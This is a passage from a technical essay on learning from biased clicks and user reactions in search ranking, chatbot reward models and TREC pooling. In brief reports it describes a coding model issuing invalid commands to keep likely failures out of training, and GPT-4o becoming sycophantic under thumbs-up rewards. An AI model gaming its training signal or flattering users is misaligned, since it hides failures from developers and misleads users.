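The ranker therefore trains on this result as 35 percent relevant rather than irrelevant. At rank 1, where people look 80 percent of the time, the same result without a click would count as only 12 percent relevant. The method then re-estimates relevance and propensities from these filled-in values and repeats.

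Companies such as Airbnb and Yandex use a simpler design, the two-tower model. One neural network scores the document, and another scores its position and sometimes other circumstances, such as the user's device. The log-odds of a click are the sum of the two scores. After training, the developer discards the position network and ranks documents by the document score alone. The position score works much like the order term in the Bradley-Terry model. The two-tower model differs slightly from the position-based model, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding log-odds.

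### Trust bias and doubly robust estimation

The position-based model assumes that people who see an irrelevant result never click it. But students in the eye-tracking experiments often chose the first result even when judges preferred the second. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) describes a model that allows for this trust bias by giving each rank its own rate of mistaken clicks.

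Suppose users always click a relevant result if they see it, and also click an irrelevant one 10 percent of the time at rank 1 but never at rank 5. The click rate at rank 1 is then

0.8 × (r + 0.1 × (1 − r)) = 0.08 + 0.72 × r

To recover r, a developer has to subtract 0.08 before dividing by 0.72. The 24 percent click rate from the earlier example now implies a relevance of 0.22 instead of 0.30. Weighting alone can't make this correction, because it multiplies the mistaken clicks along with the real ones.

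Doubly robust estimation deals with variance. It starts with a model that predicts each document's relevance from its features, then uses the clicks to correct the prediction:

estimate = predicted relevance + average of (actual click − predicted click) ÷ propensity

The propensity here is the average chance of being seen across all the ranks where the old ranker might put the document. Versions of the method from other fields require a record of who saw what, which click logs lack, so Oosterhuis uses the chance of being seen at each rank instead.

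Doubly robust estimation improves on plain inverse propensity scoring mainly for documents that the old ranker places unpredictably. Suppose an engine shows five results and varies them at random, and a document with a small chance of appearing never does. Plain inverse propensity scoring estimates its relevance as zero, while the doubly robust estimate stays at the predicted value. If the document happens to appear more often than expected, the predicted clicks rise too, so the extra clicks don't inflate its score. The two estimates are the same for a document that always appears at the same rank, because the prediction cancels out and leaves the click rate divided by the propensity.

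The name refers to a second advantage. The estimate is right on average when either the predicted relevance or the old ranker's placement probabilities are correct, as long as the developer knows how likely people are to see each rank. In Oosterhuis's experiments with five-result pages, the method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what inverse propensity scoring achieved with a billion.

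### The test on Baidu's data

Researchers have tested most of these methods on simulated clicks. They take a dataset with expert judgments, generate clicks from something like the position-based model, and check whether the method recovers the judgments from those clicks. A method can do very well on such a test because the simulated users behave exactly as it assumes.

In 2022 Baidu released records of 1.2 billion searches, along with expert grades for nearly 400,000 query-document pairs. In Baidu's first test on this data, four standard corrections did no better overall than treating clicks as plain relevance labels. But that test had serious flaws. It used propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders. A random ordering of the documents would have scored higher than any of the trained rankers.

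Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison more carefully in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They removed the placeholders and trained rankers on about 1.8 million searches. They estimated position bias with three methods based on natural rank changes and one based on expectation-maximisation. All four estimates showed a strong bias towards the top of the page, so the clicks did contain a bias to correct. They clipped propensities at 0.1, tuned every method and ran each one five times, then scored the rankings against expert grades for 6,985 queries.

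They compared each correction with an uncorrected ranker trained with the same objective. The simplest objective scores each result separately, another considers the whole list, and a third, LambdaRank, gives more weight to pairs whose order most affects the ranking score. The table shows results for rankers that used the team's own language model to represent queries and documents. The ranking score is DCG over the first ten results, and lower click prediction error is better.

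| Objective | Correction | Ranking score | Click prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| Separate results | Two-tower | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| Separate results | Expectation-maximisation | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| Separate results | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Whole list | None | 7.84 | – |
| Whole list | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.89 | – |
| Whole list | Dual learning | 7.89 | – |
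| LambdaRank | None | 8.23 | – |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | – |

Every correction that Hager and colleagues tested on click prediction improved it, but the rankings hardly changed. The largest ranking gain from a correction was 0.11, whereas switching from an objective that treats each result separately to LambdaRank added 0.69 without any correction. Inverse propensity scoring made the ranking significantly worse with the simplest objective and slightly better with an objective that treats the list as a whole. The pattern was broadly the same with two other sets of input features.

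When Hager and colleagues used the corrections to train the language model itself, the effects were larger but mostly harmful. With the simplest objective, the two-tower method raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.30. With an objective over whole lists, the uncorrected model scored 8.48, compared with 7.80 for dual learning and 7.45 for inverse propensity scoring.

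Most surprisingly, BM25 scored 9.54 without any tuning, higher than every ranker trained on clicks. BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by how well their words match the query. Some of the trained rankers had the BM25 score among their inputs, yet after training on clicks they ranked worse than BM25 alone.

### Possible explanations and newer tests

Hager and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure, including that users and experts may want different things. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) notes that a click can reflect a page's reputation or practical use as well as its subject. The experts also did not know the searcher's circumstances. A correction might therefore improve the ranking for users without improving its score on the experts' labels. That would fit the better click predictions, but a model can also predict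 clicks more accurately just by learning that people click the top of the page, without ranking results any better.

The training and test data also differed. The rankers learned from results that Baidu put in its top ten, whereas the experts graded documents from the top thousand, many of them presumably poor. Only 13 percent of the test queries appeared in the training data. A ranker trained only on fairly good documents learns little about rejecting bad ones, which could explain why simple word matching did so well, and correcting for position wouldn't solve that problem.

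The experiment covered one search engine and one kind of bias, and it didn't include doubly robust estimation. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel reported that their method substantially improved a working search engine, so real users can benefit from the correction. But the Baidu results are a good reason to distrust success in simulations and to check a corrected ranker against something other than clicks.

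A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024), investigated whether Baidu's existing ranker had placed good documents at the top so consistently that a model might attribute their clicks to position rather than relevance. De Haan and Hager trained a model to imitate Baidu's ranking and found that it beat random order on expert grades, so the conditions for this problem were present. Yet a two-tower model scored slightly but significantly higher than an uncorrected one, 7.62 against 7.46. Two published remedies designed for this problem lowered its score to 7.49 and 7.43. The two-tower model also did no worse on queries that Baidu's ranker already handled well.

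A ranker trained on expert grades scored 10.95 in the same test, even though it had far less training data. It had an advantage because the test used the same kind of grades. Its lead was largest on queries where Baidu's own ranker did badly, possibly because users never saw the best documents for those queries and so couldn't click them.

Researchers continue to propose better corrections. *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2024) and *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) both train on about 485,000 Baidu searches and evaluate against the same expert grades, so any mismatch between experts and users affects their results too. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes a method that predicts each document's rank, then uses the difference between predicted and actual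 rank to separate the effects of position and relevance. It reports better rankings than existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data. The method also removes the estimated effect of position from the clicks used to choose between versions of a ranker, since raw clicks could favour the wrong version.

A developer can't tell from any of this how much bias remains after a correction. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) identifies the lack of such a measure as a major weakness of current methods.

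### Telling position and relevance apart

Sometimes no method can separate position from relevance, however many clicks it has. Suppose document A always appears at rank 1 and gets clicks in 24 percent of searches, while document B always appears at rank 5 and gets clicks in 8 percent. All three of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Chance of seeing rank 1 | Chance of seeing rank 5 | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
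|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

B may be better than A, equally good or much worse. More searches would make the click rates more precise but wouldn't show which of these is true, which statisticians call an identification problem. Showing A at rank 5 in a few searches would solve it. If A's click rate there is 6 percent, people are a quarter as likely to see rank 5 as rank 1, which means B is better than A.

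Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, work out exactly how many swaps between ranks a dataset needs. They represent each rank as a point and connect two points if the same document has appeared at both ranks for the same query. The clicks determine the order of relevance only if a path connects every rank to every other. If ranks 1 and 2 form one group and ranks 3 to 5 another, a developer can compare documents within each group but not between them. One swap between the groups connects them, so a company may need far fewer swaps than it would make at random.

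The choice of swap affects how many showings are needed to get an answer. By Chen and colleagues' formula, moving a document with a relevance of 0.4 between ranks that people see 80 and 5 percent of the time takes about seven times as many showings as moving it between ranks they see 60 and 50 percent of the time. If a company can't swap anything, it can treat two ranks as equally visible, which connects the groups but introduces some error.

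Adding causes of bias makes gaps more likely. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) gives the example of five positions, three content types and two device types, which make 30 combinations that the data must all connect.

More encouragingly, their main result is that similar documents at different ranks can substitute for swapping documents between ranks, because rankers normally score documents by shared features. If two nearly identical pages appear at ranks 1 and 5 for different queries, the difference in their click rates shows the effect of position. In simulations, two-tower models recovered the true position bias this way even though the ranking for each query never changed. However, each extra feature makes it harder to find similar documents at different ranks.

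Earlier simulations suggested that two-tower models get steadily worse as the old ranker gets better. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke trace much of this decline to the way researchers simulated a good ranker, which was to sort documents by expert grade. The grades reflected information about the documents that the new model couldn't learn from their features, so the model attributed the effect of that information to position. When the team used a ranker trained on the features instead, most of the decline disappeared.

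The same thing can happen outside simulations, for instance if a company's old ranker used business rules that nobody recorded. The quality of the old ranker makes no difference if the new model describes user behaviour correctly and the data connects all the ranks, but if the model is wrong, a fixed ranking magnifies its errors. A ranker that put the worst documents first caused just as much distortion as a good one, so the distortion comes from consistently placing certain documents at certain ranks.

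This also weakens Hager and colleagues' argument that an identification problem was unlikely for Baidu because four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers. All four relied on the position-based model and on rank changes that Baidu had probably not made at random, so they could share the same error.

The safest remedy is to randomise some rankings. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its document's chance of appearing at that rank can then correct most of the distortion from the old ranker, but not the errors the model would make anyway. In simulations where the ranking never varied, this weighting had no effect because no document could appear at another rank.

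## Learning from what chat users click, copy and rate

Paid side-by-side labels hardly need the corrections that search engines apply to clicks. The annotator sees both responses and has to choose one, and the software can assign the sides at random. Inverse propensity scoring would therefore give every label the same weight and change nothing. The main exceptions are long responses that annotators don't finish and pairs they may skip.

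Ordinary chatbot users usually see one response and choose whether to react, and hardly any do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of messages from Meta's chatbot get a heart. A user who doesn't react may be delighted, annoyed or in a hurry.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses satisfy their users. If 2 percent of satisfied users and 10 percent of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. The ratings are then 44 percent positive, although 80 percent of the responses satisfied their users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with a larger gap, where 34 percent of the feedback was positive but the estimated true quality was 83 percent.

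### The signals and what they may mean

Each signal has an obvious reading and at least one other plausible explanation:

| Signal | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The response was good | The user was ending a friendly conversation |
| Thumbs down | Something went wrong | The user disliked a justified refusal |
| Copying | The response was useful | The user wanted to check it elsewhere |
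| Regenerating | The response was poor | The user wanted a second idea |
| Editing the result | The response needed fixing | The user's plans changed |
| Correcting or rephrasing | The response missed the point | The user thought of a new requirement |

Follow-up messages contain far more feedback than hearts do. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in about 110 public conversations. In WildChat, a collection of everyday tasks, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare, but people who got what they wanted may have left without sending a second message. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and it caught only 36 percent of the messages that contained any.

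A correction doesn't always mean the response was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. When they used a language model to sort negative feedback from real conversations, it classified only 48 percent as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

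### Preference and willingness to react

A developer who treats every silent user as dissatisfied will mislabel many good responses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that treats silence as a mixture of approval and disapproval. Their main example is copying. They assume that a user copies a response only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act, which gives four groups:

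| Group | Likes the response | Inclined to act | Copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative-passive | No | No | No |

A copied response must belong to the first group. An uncopied one could belong to any of the other three, so ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each. Two small neural networks read the same numerical summary of the prompt and response. One estimates q, the chance that the user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is inclined to act. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probabilities for an uncopied response are:

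- negative-active: (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − q × t)
- positive-passive: q × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − q × t)
- negative-passive: (1 − q) × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − q × t)

Suppose q is 0.6 for both factual answers and casual conversation. If 90 percent of users are inclined to copy factual answers, an uncopied one has a 13 percent chance of being positive-passive. If 10 percent are inclined to copy casual conversation, an uncopied reply has a 57 percent chance.

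These probabilities become the training labels. Let w be 1 for a copied response and the positive-passive probability for an uncopied one. The penalty for the preference network is

−w × log q − (1 − w) × log(1 − q)

The other network's penalty has the same form, with t in place of q and the negative-active probability as the label for uncopied responses. At each step, the method recalculates the group probabilities, holds them fixed and updates both networks. Regression-based expectation-maximisation fills in missing clicks with the same formula, using the chance of being seen where ImplicitRM uses the chance of acting.

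Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, the preference penalty is unbiased, meaning that on average it matches the penalty a developer would calculate if they knew every user's real opinion. That condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities depend on q, which the method is trying to learn.

Data on copying can't ensure that the condition holds. If 12 percent of users copy a certain kind of response, q could be 0.6 and t 0.2, or the reverse. Both pairs predict the copying rate perfectly, and on average the training penalties wouldn't move the model from one pair to the other. Search engines can solve this problem because rank affects whether people see a page but not whether the page is relevant. ImplicitRM has no input that affects users' willingness to act but not their preference.

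### Results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets that already had ratings. They converted the ratings to good or bad, simulated which good responses users would copy, and hid the other labels during training. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
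|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse propensity scoring did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, probably because it still treated every uncopied response as bad. ImplicitRM did better partly because it allows for hidden approval. Removing the positive-passive group, which represents that approval, lowered its R² on HelpSteer from 0.31 to 0.24.

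The simulation was much easier than real use. As the paper describes it, every good response was equally likely to be copied, whatever the prompt, so the test left out the difference between factual answers and casual conversation, which was the reason for estimating t separately. The simulation also supplied feedback on 10 to 90 percent of good responses, depending on the setting, whereas Meta's users put a heart on one message in a thousand.

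A policy trained with ImplicitRM's reward model also responded safely to more of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests (92.6 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a policy trained without correction). But the simulated users approved of safe responses, and real users who make harmful requests often don't. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Han and colleagues similarly found that a reward model trained on hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

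### Training on real reactions

In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions without separating preference from willingness to react. They labelled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 otherwise, and trained on a million examples. The model's average scores predicted the live rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

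They then trained policies on this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7 percent and lowered the helpfulness score by 4 percent. A larger weight raised hearts by 28 percent, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, but lowered helpfulness by 16 percent. The biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

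The policies also learned to say goodbye more often. With the larger weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and some conversations filled with repeated farewells. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation.

Suppose 60 percent of users like a response and one in 600 of those users leaves a heart, so the rate of hearts is 0.1 percent. If adding a farewell makes satisfied users twice as likely to leave a heart, the rate doubles even though nobody likes the response more. A search ranker can't rewrite the page to make people look at the fifth result more often, but a chat policy writes the text that prompts users to react. Training the policy can change how likely satisfied users are to react, so estimates of these propensities made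 before training may be wrong afterwards.

A policy can even influence which of its failures enter the data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on signs such as whether users keep its edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Training on user behaviour still brought modest improvements. In live tests, 2.3 percent more edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1 percent.

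### Learning from what users say

Users' follow-up messages can explain what was wrong with an answer as well as signal dissatisfaction. To test whether the explanation helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch, and then trained smaller models on the new answers. With WildChat data, one model scored 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, after training on answers that used the complaints, compared with 6.38 for answers written from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without. The model had scored 26.0 before this training, so training on answers that used the complaints made it worse on WildBench.

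Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that automated evaluation hides the value of feedback. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them. A strong model fixed 96 percent of the errors with feedback explaining the solution and 86 percent without feedback. A weaker model fixed 78 percent with feedback and 43 percent without. In cases where the strong model fixed the error only with feedback, a language model judge preferred the corrected answer just 55 percent of the time. Otherwise it declared a tie or chose the answer that was still wrong.

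This is good evidence that a judge can miss improvements that come from feedback. It doesn't overturn the training result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions, and a language model wrote the feedback on the planted errors. They found a similar pattern with real complaints, but the software's ratings of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a person's (kappa of 0.24).

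### What takes the place of rank

Chat has no exact equivalent of search rank. A search engine can show the same page at two ranks, measure how rank affects clicks, and apply the result to every other page at those ranks. In chat, the chance of a reaction depends on the task, the user's habits, the design of the buttons and the stage of the conversation. The company that runs the chatbot could randomise some of these, for example by making the rating buttons more prominent for some users. That would show how much the buttons matter, but not how willingness to react differs between tasks such as telling a joke and calculating tax, because the same response can't be shown under both tasks.

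A company can also randomise which model answers. If users are equally willing to react to both models, the difference in reaction rates reflects preference. This can fail, as with Meta's farewells, if one model's style draws more reactions from equally satisfied users.

Thumbs have a further problem. The assumption least likely to hold is that willingness to react doesn't depend on satisfaction once the prompt and response are known. ImplicitRM's derivation includes this assumption. It matters less for copying, where a dissatisfied user leaves no trace either way, but dissatisfied users can leave a thumbs down and often seem readier to react than satisfied ones. Suppose 2 percent of responses get a thumbs up and 2 percent get a thumbs down. All of these explanations fit:

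| Satisfactory responses | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.5% |

Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as two equations with three unknowns. They simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on data in which 62 percent of responses were good. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26 percent, and inverse propensity weighting by topic raised it to 38 percent. The weighting corrected for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users being more likely to rate within a topic.

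They got closer, to 55 percent, by giving their statistical model rough figures for how often satisfied users react and how much more often dissatisfied users do, but the plausible range was still 38 to 72 percent. These assumptions were also close to the rates built into the simulation, so the result shows that knowing the rates helps, but not how to find them. When the simulated users did not react more to bad responses, the same assumptions produced an error of 12 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 for the raw ratings.

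Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking estimates against a small set of interactions that people have judged. A developer who draws that set at random, including conversations without reactions, can measure quality directly. With 300 judgments and a true quality of 80 percent, the estimate would usually fall between 75 and 85 percent. Annotators would have to guess what each user wanted, so paying a random sample of users to rate their own conversations may be better where privacy rules allow.

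### What pleases in the moment

Correcting for who responds recovers the opinion users would have given if everyone had responded, but it can't show whether that opinion is a good training target. If 70 percent of users like a flattering answer when they read it and only 40 percent would still approve a month later, a perfect correction still gives 70 percent.

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably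 amplified the shift.

Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's account, which it called an early assessment, doesn't separate the effect of thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Selection may have contributed if users who enjoy agreement are also more likely to leave a thumbs up. But paid annotators, who have to choose, also tend to favour agreement, so collecting ratings from every user probably wouldn't have removed the problem.

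In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a New York Times report that one version of the April update had won its live tests because users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic. Long-term satisfaction is therefore hard to measure, because return visits can reward sycophancy just as thumbs-up ratings can.

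For advice, it may work better to ask users for another rating after they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares ratings of ordinary conversations with Claude to ratings of conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The risky conversations had a higher share of thumbs up. The share was well below average when users seemed to have already adopted distorted values or taken distorted actions, which suggests that some came to regret them. But it was above average when users seemed to have already adopted distorted beliefs. A later rating won't expose a false belief that the user still holds, so a developer needs someone else to check the facts.

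## Pooling and the documents nobody judged

Most chatbot responses never get a rating, and most documents in a search test collection never get a judgment. TREC's assessors read only a pool of top results from many search systems, and everything else counts as not relevant. A system that finds a good document outside the pool therefore gets no credit for it. (Preference data has a similar gap, because annotators compare only the responses a developer shows them.)

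### How pooling works

Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in a 1975 report on an "ideal" test collection. According to Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, British research funding couldn't cover the cost, and the plan went unused until TREC began in the early 1990s.

For TREC-8, in 1999, 41 groups submitted 129 runs, each containing one system's ranked results for all 50 topics. For each topic, NIST pooled the top 100 documents from 71 of these runs and removed the duplicates. The average pool held about 1,740 documents, out of a possible 7,100, because systems often find the same documents. Assessors judged 86,830 documents in all and found 4,728 relevant.

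The average pool was 0.3 percent of the collection. A random sample of the same size would have contained about one known relevant document for every three topics, so NIST had to draw the pool from documents that search systems had retrieved.

Because the systems' results overlap, assessors also judge more of each run than NIST guarantees. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) describes this effect in TREC-COVID, a 2020 project to build a test collection from research on the coronavirus. The first round guaranteed judgments for only seven documents per topic from each contributing run, yet for most runs, assessors had judged more than 20 of the top 50 documents on a typical topic.

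Suppose the topic is the effect of foreign textile imports on US industry, and the pool contains the top three documents from systems A and B. The assessor accepts documents 1 and 2 and rejects documents 3 and 4. A later system, C, ranks document 5 first. This document is a story about mills closing because of cheap cloth from abroad. It is clearly relevant, but it never uses the words "textile" or "imports", and neither A nor B ranked it in the top three, so the assessor never judged it.

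| System | Ranking | Average precision if document 5 counts as not relevant | Average precision if an assessor accepts document 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| C | 5, 1, 2 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

C is the best of the three systems, but the original judgments put it last.

### The leave-out-uniques test

In 1998 Justin Zobel investigated whether this happened in the TREC-3, TREC-4 and TREC-5 collections. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, report that he found many relevant documents missing from the pools, especially for topics that already had many. Recall figures were therefore too high. If a system finds 60 of 80 known relevant documents, its apparent recall is 75 percent. If there are another 40 relevant documents that nobody judged and the system found none of them, its true recall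 is 50 percent.

But Zobel also found that the collections ranked systems fairly, including systems that hadn't contributed to the pools. His method, now called the leave-out-uniques test, takes a run that did contribute, finds the relevant documents that only it added to the pool, counts them as not relevant, and scores the run again. The new score is roughly what the run would have received if it had been submitted after the judging. Repeating this for every run gives the average change in score for the collection.

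One group's runs often resemble one another, so later researchers used a stricter version that removes the documents found only by that group:

| Collection | Documents removed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | Unique to one run | 2.2% |
| TREC-5 | Unique to one run | 0.5% |
| TREC-8, news | Unique to one group | 0.8% |
| TREC-9, web | Unique to one group | 1.1% |
| TREC-8, cross-language | Unique to one group | 6.3% |
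| TREC 2001, cross-language | Unique to one group | 8.0% |

Changing the assessor or the topics can also move scores by a percent or two, so researchers treated the smaller figures as noise. Scores changed more in the cross-language collections, where queries and documents are in different languages, because few groups took part for some languages. An 8 percent drop would lower a score of 0.300 to 0.276, which could easily move a system down several places in the ranking.

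The test can fail to detect that many relevant documents are missing from the pool if every system works in much the same way. The systems then all find and miss the same documents, so few documents are unique to one group and removing them changes little.

### One unusual run

In 2005 TREC built a collection called AQUAINT from about a million news stories, roughly twice as many documents as in its earlier news collections. It reused 50 old topics on which systems had done badly. NIST pooled the top 55 documents, instead of the usual 100, from each of 50 runs. The organisers still expected good pools, because the runs used many different methods and people had helped with several of the searches. Zobel's work also suggested that pooling the top 50 documents from each run was enough, although pooling the top 10 was not.

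One of the runs came from Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research. Because the topics were old, assessors had already judged documents for them in an earlier collection. Buckley's system built each query from the 250 terms that appeared most often in the documents judged relevant, then adjusted the term weights to fit that collection. These queries scored a mean average precision of 0.90 on the old collection but 0.266 on the new one, slightly above the median run.

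Yet this mediocre run supplied about 405 relevant documents that no other run had found, out of the 2,750 documents it added to the pools. That was the highest share in the history of TREC's main collections. Previously, the runs that found many unique relevant documents had been the best ones, usually those where a person had removed bad results. Without its 405 documents, the Sabir run's score fell from 0.266 to 0.202, which is the score another group would have got by building the same system a year later if the Sabir run had never been pooled.

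The average change across all runs was only 3.2 percent, so anyone who looked only at the average could have missed the problem. The next largest drop was 12 percent, for a University of Maryland run in which people had screened the results. No other run lost more than 8 percent.

Buckley and colleagues compared the relevant documents for the same topics in the two collections to find out what the other systems had missed. On average, a word from the topic's title appeared in 59 percent of the relevant documents in the old collection and 72 percent in the new one. The figure was higher in the new collection for 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only Sabir found, the figure was 53 percent.

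Their explanation is that documents containing the title words had filled the pools. Search systems rank such documents first, and a larger collection has more of them. Suppose 60 documents match a title closely in a small collection and 600 do in one ten times larger. A pool of the top 100 has room for other documents in the small collection, but not in the large one, where relevant documents that use other words rank too low to be judged. A pool depth that works for one collection can therefore be too shallow for a larger one.

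The two collections also had different assessors and somewhat different kinds of documents. Buckley and colleagues thought neither difference was likely to change how often title words appear in relevant documents. The Sabir run is stronger evidence, because it retrieved relevant documents that contained fewer title words and that 49 other runs had missed.

They suspected the same bias in two TREC collections of 25 million web pages, where title words appeared in about 90 percent of the known relevant documents. The leave-out-uniques test gave a low average of 3.9 percent for the second collection. But most of its runs had searched with the title words alone, so the figure could be low because they missed the same relevant documents.

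The evidence that the pools for these web collections are biased is circumstantial. In a smaller web collection from TREC-8, title words appeared in 85 percent of relevant documents. Buckley and colleagues used a Sabir-style run to search it for missing relevant documents and found less than one per topic, so a high rate of title words doesn't prove that a pool is biased.

Comparisons between systems that contributed to a biased pool should still be fair. If a later system beats them, that result is also valid, because missing judgments can only lower its score. But a better method may look no better than the old ones, and researchers may abandon it as a result. Buckley and colleagues thought this could happen to systems that search for concepts instead of particular words.

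### Neural systems and the TREC-8 pools

Neural search systems, which can match a query to a document that uses different words, later let researchers test that concern. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, ran three neural systems and two traditional ones on the TREC-8 collection. They pooled the top 50 documents from these runs with those from 52 old runs that hadn't contributed to the original pools. Assessors then judged the 3,842 pooled documents that nobody had judged before.

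Only 158 of the newly judged documents were relevant, and no run had more than 23 of these, or about one for every two topics. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of 134 runs was 0.993. One topic did change noticeably, gaining four relevant documents, and a neural run rose 53 places on it. But nearly all the fully automatic runs had done badly on that topic, so the run's average precision only had to rise from 0.002 to 0.019.

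The neural systems were fairly weak. None had been trained on this collection, and two of the three scored below BM25, the traditional word-matching formula, so better neural systems might find more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues reply that a system would be scored unfairly only if, on many topics, it found many such documents and ranked them above most of the known ones. That seems unlikely for a collection of half a million documents with deep pools.

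*On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) examined pools made from only the top ten documents of each run. According to Voorhees and colleagues, it warned that these shallow pools may be unfair to neural systems if only traditional systems contributed to them.

### More varied systems

The TREC-8 pools owed much of their quality to manual runs, in which people helped with the searches, for example by rewriting queries or checking results. Nearly a quarter of the relevant documents, 1,131 of 4,728, came only from manual runs. Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents, then tried to recover them with new pools from the neural systems and the leftover automatic runs, but found fewer than 100.

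Losing about 1,000 relevant documents hardly changed the ranking of systems (tau was 0.98 for average precision). The manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed ahead on the documents they shared with other runs. The automatic runs hadn't returned the lost documents in their top 100, so the loss did little to lower their scores.

Variety among runs helps less when a collection is large relative to its pools. The AQUAINT pools were biased even though the runs were more varied than usual, and nobody would have noticed the bias without that variety. Robertson wrote in 2008 that pooling was under suspicion partly because fewer and less varied groups were entering each track, and manual searches take a lot of work.

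Someone building a small collection alone can run several kinds of search system instead of waiting for other groups to take part. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) describes a medical collection of 63,650 passages with pools from six systems. Moving from its initial pool to the top 20 passages of five systems raised recall of a reference set, by a lenient standard, from about 0.49 to 0.99. The improvement is large, but the figure doesn't account for relevant passages missing from the reference set.

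### Sampling with known probabilities

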